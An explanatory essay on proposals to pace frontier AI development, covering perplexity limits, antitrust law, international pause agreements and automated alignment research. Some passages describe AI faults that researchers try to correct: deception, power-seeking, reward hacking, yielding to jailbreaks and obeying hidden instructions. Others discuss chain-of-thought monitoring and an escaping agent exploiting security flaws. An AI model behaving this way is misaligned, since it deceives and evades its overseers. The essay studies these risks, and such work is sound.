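OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, averaged over tokens, which are the short pieces into which a model splits text. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 to the three tokens that actually come next. The natural logarithms are −0.11, −0.69 and −1.61, so the log-perplexity is their average with the sign reversed, 0.80. The perplexity is e^0.80, or about 2.2. If the last probability rose from 0.2 to 0.3, the log-perplexity would fall to 0.67.

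These are the scores on OpenAI's main test set, with what OpenAI associates with them, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports. The perplexities in the middle column follow from the scores:

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to open mathematics problems |
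| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown, but OpenAI expects new abilities |

Pachocki thinks AI could produce many advances in pre-training in quick succession as soon as 2027, and that safety work is unlikely to keep up. Developers would therefore commit not to go below an agreed score until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour.

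The proposal has large gaps. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. The proposal also leaves open how anyone would measure or verify the milestone, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). But Anterola and colleagues found that the companies' existing thresholds differ too much for outsiders to compare, a problem that a common measure would address.

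Perplexity is hard to game in some ways. An auditor with the model and some unseen text can compute it directly, without relying on the model's best performance on a task. Leaked test questions, which spoil many benchmarks, would also matter less, because a model that had seen the test text would score better, and under a limit a better score would count against its maker.

Under a limit, a company would want its model to look less capable than it is, and could train it on less text like that in the test. OpenAI's test set comes from its own codebase, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), so a competitor's model that had seen less similar code might score badly but be just as capable.

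A developer could also change how its model splits text into tokens. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens with a log-perplexity of 0.8 per token, and another splits it into 200 longer tokens with a log-perplexity of 1.0. Both totals are 200, so the models predict the file equally well, but the second would look no better than GPT-3.5. Dividing the total by the number of bytes instead of tokens removes the difference. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, suggests this for future comparisons. For now, Microsoft has reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. This is directly comparable with OpenAI's scores because it uses the same tokens and OpenAI let Microsoft use its test set.

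Perplexity misses much of the progress made after pre-training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's own perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, despite all the progress in between. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed all of that progress. Pachocki's limits would also use other measurements, which would have to detect much of what perplexity misses.

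Scores near the bottom of the scale are also hard to interpret. No model can reach zero, because all text is partly unpredictable, but nobody knows how low the score can go. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes Pachocki's warning that, near the lowest possible score, smaller gains would correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. Setting a limit a few hundredths too low could therefore be a large mistake.

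thezvi still wants every frontier company to publish its scores, if only to show how quickly its own models improve. Anthropic had not done so by the end of November. It may have had little choice, because securities law restricts what it can say until 14 December, following its stock-market launch.

### The antitrust difficulty

An agreement between companies to limit capability carries the same risk under the Sherman Act as an agreement to cap compute. American courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to restrict output. Felstead thinks a court might put a coordinated pause in that category.

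He compares versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and others working on similar models pause too. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, the legal risk is small because the companies have made no agreement. A formal contract between companies to pause carries the most legal risk. As a middle option, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. This would be easier to defend than a contract between the companies, though one company's failed test would still reduce another's output.

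A commitment to pause, a duty to notify the others and a penalty for cheating would make the agreement work in the payoff table. They also create the legal risk, because each helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

Safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient with AI companies, because the dangers are catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not their customers. But a company's lawyers also have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by state attorneys general, who are not bound by federal promises.

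Amodei has asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*) and for regulation of every American frontier company. He considers regulation the most effective way to pace AI because it would also cover companies that refuse to cooperate. Felstead agrees that a legal requirement to stop would remove most of the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

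The antitrust waiver has had a poor reception. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that requests for both regulation and an antitrust exemption set off "all of my alarm bells". Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules behind a waiver. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts in Congress.

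Others think companies do not need an antitrust waiver. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google about safety for weeks without one. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 federal policy statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyberattacks. The statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Both sides are probably partly right, because companies can already exchange warnings about dangerous behaviour, but an agreement on the pace of development is a much greater legal risk. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, has offered to meet any frontier company that has a concern, so a company could show him a draft limit and ask whether the division would object.

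### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. Altman says the companies also agreed to set safety standards and best practices, and he presents Pachocki's proposal as a way to continue that work.

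The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its controls, auditors and committees do not limit how fast a company may go, so a company could honour all three commitments and still double its research compute. The accord would also give little protection to companies that went further and agreed on a common limit, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue.

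Auditing may still be a useful starting point. If auditors examined compute records, for example, companies would already have a way to verify a compute cap before they agreed on one.

### The MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement in which a coalition of states, led by the United States and China, would adopt restrictions to prevent superintelligence until people can build it safely, which they think could take decades.

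1. Training. Runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be free.
2. Chips. States would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and move any cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into monitored facilities.
3. Research. States would forbid work that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification, such as better training algorithms.

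The training limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times the maximum. A company with 100,000 H100s would reach the limit in seven hours. People could still use existing models.

At the same speed per chip, 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, but only 18 days to reach 10^22. So a small unmonitored cluster could do a run that requires approval, but not one that is banned. Developers could try to get around this by linking many small clusters over the internet. A hundred of them could in principle reach 10^24 operations in 18 days, although slow connections would lengthen that considerably. The states would have to look for such networks as well as for large buildings.

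Scher and colleagues propose finding chips through a combination of sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track because the chip supply chain is concentrated. Inspectors would then check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

The coalition would build up the system in stages. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips could do part of the checking, which would allow more uses with fewer visits. The coalition would add countries over time, and it could change the thresholds. It could also extend the research restrictions if a different approach to AI seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

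The research ban exists because a compute threshold gets weaker as methods improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a legal run three years from now could do what takes 2.7 × 10^25 operations today. But research is much harder to inspect than a data centre. A few people can work out an idea on a whiteboard and test it in a run too small to need approval. Scher and colleagues suggest drawing on experience with restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research. Those fields were never part of an ordinary software industry, so the comparison is only partly reassuring.

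Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and some governments might abuse the powers involved. They accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10% chance of extinction is intolerable. Someone who puts the risk far lower, or thinks ordinary safety work will reduce it, has little reason to accept them. Scher and colleagues also concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

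### Plan A

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They let AI advance to the level of top human experts, pause development in 2035 and resume it in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its compute, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Training takes place only in audited clusters.

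Plan A and the MIRI agreement differ most over how far AI should advance before development stops. Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI can automate AI research, because they do not trust anyone to control what follows. Plan A would stop later and use very capable AI systems to help with safety research, so it depends much more on people being able to control those systems.

The MIRI agreement would forbid dangerous research, whereas Plan A would make all AI research public. Publication would serve the same purpose as in the group's domestic proposal for safety research, but it would also give useful methods to any country outside the agreement.

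AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could gain years or even decades, while domestic limits in the US could gain about one year before China caught up. However, verification between states has to withstand tampering by governments, which have more ways to interfere with equipment than companies do. The group wants engineers to prepare devices that record the traffic between chips, and ways to refit data centres so that they can run models but not train them. If a crisis came before these were ready, the US and China might both have to switch off most of their AI chips, because neither could tell what the other was using its chips for.

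A long pause would also create an overhang of unused chips. Plan A proposes to deal with this through "mutually assured compute destruction", modeled on the nuclear doctrine that neither side could attack without being destroyed itself. The threat would have to stay credible for years, and mistaking an accident for a breach would be dangerous.

### How growing compute weakens an agreement

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan asks how long two countries could keep up a pause like this. His model has a leader and a follower six months behind, which advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning knowledge it gets from the leader. Gan sets the numbers so that diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress at first.

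If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. If both stop and the follower secretly restarts, the leader therefore has up to 12 months to notice and respond. That time shrinks as the pause goes on, because both countries keep adding chips and their compute doubles every six months. A follower that secretly restarted at month 24 could reach the leader's level in 5.7 months, even though neither side's models had improved during the pause.

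A shorter window makes monitoring harder. To have a 90% chance of catching a violation within 12 months, inspectors would need about a 17% chance of finding it in any one month. To catch it within 5.7 months, they would need about 33%. A secret project would also use a smaller share of the country's chips as the total grew. Suppose the project needs 10,000 chips. In a country with 100,000, it would have to hide 10% of them. After two years of doubling every six months, the country would have 1.6 million, and the project would have to hide only 0.6%.

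Countries will pay for monitoring only as long as it costs less than they gain from the agreement. In Gan's main example this stops being true when the window falls below 6.9 months, and the date depends on the terms:

| Terms | How long both countries can sustain the pause |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
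| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

Plan A's pause would last 60 months, about twice as long as the longest of these, but that doesn't make it impossible. The countries could combine cheaper monitoring with safety research, or limit the number of new chips, which would directly extend the time that monitoring remains effective. But an agreement that counts only training runs and lets the stock of chips grow would need better inspectors every year.

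A follower also catches up sooner when it has as much compute as the leader. If it started six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This complicates diplomacy, because a country is most likely to sign an agreement when it is treated as an equal.

Gan invented or fitted most of these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the exact months deserve little weight. He also counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes, and omits the risk that inspectors who can see enough to catch a violation might also see military secrets. Governments often refuse inspections for that reason. Even under good terms, the model has another stable outcome in which both countries race because each expects the other to.

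### The dispute over China

Most American objections to slowing down ultimately concern China. President Trump wrote in September that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres, as Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms* reports.

AI Futures Project answers that the United States has time to slow down. It puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from distillation and American algorithms. Slower American companies would give Chinese ones less to copy or steal. If China came close to overtaking, the United States could speed up again. Scher and colleagues think an American pause would gain only about six months.

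The risk of theft strengthens the case for slowing down. AI Futures Project notes that American companies cannot yet protect their models against a determined foreign government. If they race ahead with weak security, China might get the most dangerous models soon after they do. A company that improved its security while it slowed down could end up with a larger lead over China in those models.

The reply is that the leader can use its spare time only once. In Gan's model, a leader that advances more slowly than the follower does through its own research loses its lead unless it reaches the end first. Even a gentler slowdown that keeps the leader in front leaves it less time to respond later. If the follower keeps racing, a monthly risk limit and a waiting period for new models both lower the danger from the leader's own AI but raise the danger to the world as a whole, because they slow the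 leader, and let the follower catch up, when the models are most capable. Reserving minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research spreads the delay more evenly. These results weigh against AI Futures Project's preference for slowing down late in the takeoff, at least if China does not slow down too.

The American government would also have to know how close China was. Chinese companies could withhold their best models, as Anthropic has done, and their released models would then make the American lead look wider than it was.

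Some people would widen the lead over China instead of seeking an agreement. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial advantage in compute and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up, and Amodei wants to keep restrictions on China's access to advanced AI technology. Gan's model supports part of this, since anything that slows the follower's own research or reduces what it can copy gives the leader more time. *America First*, on the blog mtslive, asks whether the United States could pace AI without China's agreement if it were the only country able to produce a frontier model.

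Export controls do not slow American companies, however. They give the United States time that it might use for safety or to race further ahead. They can substitute for an agreement only if the United States also limits its own companies, and only until China makes enough chips of its own.

Beijing objects to being left out. Its Foreign Ministry called for cooperation and rejected attempts to curb the country's technological development. The state newspaper China Daily described the American companies' plan as a response to Chinese competition and compared it to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The Tom's Hardware article *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that the newspaper considers the chip restrictions a failure, citing the success of the cheaper DeepSeek and Kimi K3 models.

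Supporters of controls can reply that copying contributed to those models, which is an argument for stricter controls. But if the controls have worked as well as Anthropic says, China has good reason to see pacing as a way to make its disadvantage permanent, and to ask for chips in return for signing. The MIRI agreement addresses this by offering countries that join access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Washington would find it hard to make that offer while tightening export rules.

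China's standards agency and its internet regulator have said that AI needs monitoring because it may go beyond human control. China Daily argued that the two countries should cooperate on dangers that neither can manage alone, and called their planned talks an opportunity to do so.

Those talks followed a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. Axios reported on 25 September, in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, that the two governments would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular discussions, with the next exchange due by November. The channel could prevent a misunderstanding if, for example, a swarm of agents from one country attacked computers in the other, but it does not limit what either country trains. A more useful early step towards an agreement might be for each side to let the other's engineers test monitoring equipment on a few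 hundred chips. This would reveal little and show whether the equipment works before either government has to rely on it.

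## Whether the time gained makes AI safer

A year's delay makes people safer only if they learn something useful in that year and it still applies to the stronger models that follow. People who want to slow AI down disagree about whether either condition would be met.

### How long safety work would take

Amodei writes that slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment felt like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now that researchers have better models to study, he would spend an extra year or two on operational excellence, alignment, interpretability and testing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In his November essay, he added that the right choices could make the risks "very small".

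Lifland and his colleagues at AI Futures Project think researchers would need many years, even with AI's help, to know with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so they would use a short delay mainly for diplomacy. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China kept racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

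The two camps would therefore judge the same year differently. If safety research stalled but American and Chinese engineers agreed on how to inspect each other's chips, the year would be a success by Lifland's standard but a failure by Amodei's.

thezvi, who doubts that careful operation is enough, is more pessimistic still. In *Being Against Handoverism*, he describes the companies' plan as improving present methods of alignment and monitoring bit by bit and hoping for the best. He discusses a version by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, in which people use monitoring and well-aligned AI to keep misaligned AI below a dangerous level. Even that would need a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set one. thezvi sees no better plan than not building superintelligent AI at all, so for him the main value of a delay is the delay itself.

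How people spend the time matters too. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warned that research alone could easily take decades to produce a mature understanding of AI's risks. He wanted companies to adopt rough safety practices early and revise them as they noticed problems. If he is right, a company would learn more from a year of running safeguards on working systems than from a year of research.

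Nobody has good evidence on whether making AI safer would take an extra year or two or many years. Much depends on whether lessons from today's models apply to much stronger ones.

### How safety knowledge lowers the danger

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* shows how much depends on the productivity of safety research. The paper uses the same 18-month takeoff period as his work on compute limits and adds two sources of danger. One is having a model of a given capability in the world, which is riskier the longer it lasts. The other is each advance to a stronger model, which depends on how far capability rises but not on how fast. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both:

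monthly danger = (danger from the current model + danger from the current advance) × e^(−S)

Each time S rises by 0.69, the danger halves. A company adds to S every month by

0.086 × a × (½ + ½√(safety share ÷ 5%))

where a is the unknown productivity of safety research. With a = 1 and the usual 5% of compute for safety, a month of research removes 8.3% of all later danger. If the company put all its compute into safety, it would learn only 2.7 times as fast, because extra compute has diminishing returns.

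Gan chose the 8.3% figure, rather than measuring it, so that a year's pause at the start would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. He took both risk figures from AI Futures Project. Because he built the model on the assumption that time helps, its results can't be evidence that it does. The model is useful for working out what happens if safety research is less productive than people hope.

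### A ceiling on risk or a limit on delay

A regulator might promise that the monthly danger will never exceed a ceiling. Or it might promise that no level of capability will arrive more than, say, 12 months late, so that a rival cannot overtake. Gan calls the second promise a development deadline.

A company under a ceiling has to wait longer if safety research is less effective than expected. In Gan's scenario, where a measures that effectiveness, the ceiling delays development by 12 months if a = 1, 25 months if a = 0.5, and 52 months if a = 0.25. Under a rule that fixes how a company divides its compute, the dates are the same whatever a is, but the danger is higher when a is low.

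Can a regulator promise both? Here is the calculation with the paper's numbers:

1. Without any safety knowledge, having the final model in the world would carry a danger of 2.82 a month. (This is a rate, so it can exceed 1.) The ceiling is 0.049 for three companies together, about 57 times lower.
2. Safety research must therefore halve the danger about 5.8 times.
3. With all compute on safety and a = 1, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months.
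4. The takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more, or 30 in all.
5. Since 17.2 ÷ 30 = 0.57, no rule can keep both promises if a is below 0.57. At a = 0.5, for example, the safety work would take more than 34 months.

This is a bare minimum, because it leaves no compute for building the models. Gan also describes a plan in which the company spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so capabilities research needs only 12.5% of it instead of 50%, and the rest can go to safety. The company can keep both promises this way if a is at least 0.69, and at that value the risk of catastrophe is 8%. Gan does not know whether any plan would work if a is between 0.57 and 0.69.

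The plan also assumes that what researchers learn at the start fully protects the final models. If half of that knowledge is lost along the way, the plan fails even at a = 1.

Gan tried several rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research, adjusting each rule to use a year of delay:

| Rule | Change in the risk of catastrophe, from worst case to best |
|---|---|
| Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety | −15 to −71 percentage points |
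| Pause that moves research compute to safety | −21 to −68 |
| Risk ceiling | +24 to −74 |
| Waiting period before new models may do research | +12 to −36 |

The ceiling has both the best and the worst possible outcomes. Like the waiting period, it delays development late in the takeoff period. This delay is worthwhile if safety research becomes more productive as models improve, or if the danger continues after takeoff. Rules that move compute into safety research early are the safer choice for a regulator who doesn't know which assumptions hold.

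Slowing down can raise the danger. If safety research achieved nothing, minimum shares of compute would add 5.4 percentage points to the risk, because the company would spend longer with each dangerous model and be no better protected. A 21-month waiting period would add 16.8 points, though Amodei wants the law to require a wait of only 60 to 90 days.

### Whether to slow down early or late

In Gan's main scenario, it is a mistake for a company with a year's lead to save it for the most dangerous stage. A year's pause at the start of the takeoff period, with research compute moved to safety, cuts the risk from 75% to 15%, and no later start does better. Knowledge gained early protects every later model. Three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, so a company that waits until then has to keep a dangerous model while it learns, and has little danger left to prevent. Starting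 the pause in about month 17 or later would raise the risk.

Delaying a pause makes sense if stronger models make safety research more productive and early knowledge also goes out of date. If productivity triples over the takeoff period and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to pause is after about nine months. That leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for pausing immediately. Either effect alone makes almost no difference.

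So pausing too early does little harm in this model. But the model starts when AI can automate software engineering, a point companies have not reached yet. Someone could accept all of Gan's results and still think 2026 is too soon to use up the lead.

### Whether safety research needs newer models

Amodei's comparison with bacteria raises a problem for his proposal. If the models of 2023 were too simple to reveal much about those of 2026, today's models may be too simple to reveal much about those of 2029. Researchers might have to let capabilities advance before they can do the most useful work.

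A new model can help safety research in two ways, as something to study and as a researcher. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how well AI does the second job. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten faults in small open models:

- agreeing with a user's false belief (sycophancy);
- giving in to jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request;
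- obeying instructions hidden in the data a model reads;
- seeking power;
- deception;
- making claims that a source does not support;
- social bias;
- violating privacy;
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored;
- hiding uncertainty.

Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and get a score. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed. It was averaged over several tests in a way that made the total zero if the method failed any one of them. A separate check rejected methods that made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The best methods worked for all ten faults, including on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as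 large.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults, each with up to eight hours to develop a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people had one attempt and no chance to revise it. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved the model's behaviour and passed the check on its other abilities, though a second attempt might have fixed this. The headline figures also exaggerate the difference. Anthropic's summary reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the people 20%, but the human figure is an average over six people, and the agents'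 best method beat the best human proposal by only 20%.

The study still suggests that AI can take over a good deal of routine safety work. Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment research has far more promising ideas than people to pursue them. If so, extra researchers would help more than extra time, and AI could fill that role.

The researcher also did not have to be the newest model. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 is only two points behind Opus 4.8 on the Epoch index, so the result may not hold for larger differences in capability.

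### Safety work that nobody can score

A program or another model could score the tests for all ten faults. The paper's current title is more accurate than its earlier one, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the corrections persist through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, and agents cannot improve a score for a fault that nobody has thought to test.

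*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that the most important safety work is harder because somebody has to judge what test results imply about a model in situations too dangerous to try, and people often get this wrong. If developers train automated researchers to win human approval, the mistakes that remain will be the ones people are worst at noticing, even without any sabotage by the AI.

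Combining results is also hard. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous model one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it one time in a thousand, but if they depend on the same mistaken assumption, all three could miss it one time in ten. AI systems doing research are more likely to share mistakes than a group of people if they have the same training, so a hundred of their studies may provide much less evidence than they appear to. In most sciences, later experience exposes such errors, but with a sufficiently capable model, that might happen only after the model had done great harm.

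*Can we safely automate alignment research* offers a more hopeful view that automated researchers could test and improve the methods people use to check AI's work. That would help, but people would still have to judge whether the improved methods were good enough.

These findings support a narrow exemption from limits for safety work. Chen and colleagues' agents produced 1,601 methods. At half an hour each, the training runs took about 800 chip-hours, which a company with 100,000 chips uses in half a minute. Running the agents and the tests takes more compute, but this kind of work clearly doesn't need a large exemption. An evaluator would also have to check which scores the agents were trying to raise, since the same set-up could improve a model's coding instead of its honesty.

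The Sonnet 5 result also suggests that an older model could do part of the safety work during a waiting period. It would still need access to the new model to study and correct it, so it could do this during a wait after training but not while a limit delays training.

Chen and colleagues worry that safety research will fall behind even if it is exempt from the limits. Some faults may appear only when agents work for days, so each safety experiment would take days instead of half an hour, while capability tests usually give quicker answers. This difference in speed is an argument for slowing capabilities research as well as exempting safety research.

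### What slowing down could cost

The most obvious drawback of slowing AI is that its benefits are delayed. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Like Rodriguez, Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* predicts that today's AI will bring large benefits even without stronger models, but adds that this would take more data centres.

Gan's model roughly estimates how much customers would lose. Under the plan that works at a = 0.69, they get nothing from the company for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of its services over five years. If the regulator could be sure that a was at least 1, a different version of the plan would reduce the five-year loss to 4.1%, though customers would still lose about half of the value in the first two years. Gan does not weigh these losses against the lower risk of catastrophe.

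A compute overhang could also make the restart more dangerous, but Gan finds that it can help. If a company pauses for a year at the start and learns nothing, its extra compute takes it through the dangerous levels faster, and the risk falls by 4.7 percentage points. A pause after month 12.8 would raise the risk. But Gan assumes that rushing an advance makes it no more dangerous. If people in a hurry make more mistakes, which seems likely, the fast restart could easily do more harm than good.

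The writer Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes telling careful companies and their safety-minded employees to stop regardless of what others do. He worries that if the race continued without them, the people left running it would care less about safety. thezvi answers in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that someone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, and that people who resign and raise the alarm plainly have an effect. Alexander's argument is weaker against a legal limit, which would bind the less careful companies too.

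### What companies did with the time

Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* describes how Anthropic is using its delay. The company has moved staff to safety and security work, set up restricted computing environments to protect its most sensitive models from theft, replaced some outside software with its own, and begun reviewing its training data. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

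The repairs matter, because a thief or an escaping agent could have used some of those flaws. But the number does not show how serious the flaws were, how many remain, how many Anthropic would have fixed without a delay, or whether the company's models are better aligned. In a passage quoted in *AI thinks different*, Amodei calls the figure typical of what AI is finding across the industry. That blog post adds that some companies using Claude Mythos have found even more flaws, in software that had already been through audits and bug-hunting programmes. An opponent of slowing down could fairly point out that it took a more capable model to find these flaws.

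Anthropic could estimate how many flaws remain by having a separate team search a copy of its systems from before the repairs. If that team found 1,000 flaws and 900 of them were among the 18,000, Anthropic had probably found about 90% of the flaws, which would leave around 2,000. If only 300 were among the 18,000, about 42,000 would remain. Two teams using similar AI models would tend to miss the same flaws, so the number remaining could be higher than the estimate.

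OpenAI's pause in August was less encouraging. The testers still could not vouch for Astra's safety afterwards, and OpenAI released it anyway, as Rodriguez points out.

Amodei would have better evidence if corrections that researchers develop on one model still worked on the next, including after long training and on tasks that last for days. Lifland's view would gain support if scores on known faults kept improving while each new model had faults that nobody had a test for, as happened at OpenAI in July. Opponents of slowing down would have a stronger case if safety improved just as fast in months without any limit, or mainly when a stronger model arrived.

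Six weeks is probably too short to tell whether the time gained makes AI safer. At Gan's assumed rate of 8.3% a month, safety research would reduce the danger by about 12% in that time. If serious incidents fell in proportion, a company that used to have 100 in six weeks would have about 88, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After a year of research at that rate, it would have about 36 in six weeks, provided it was still using the same model for the same work.
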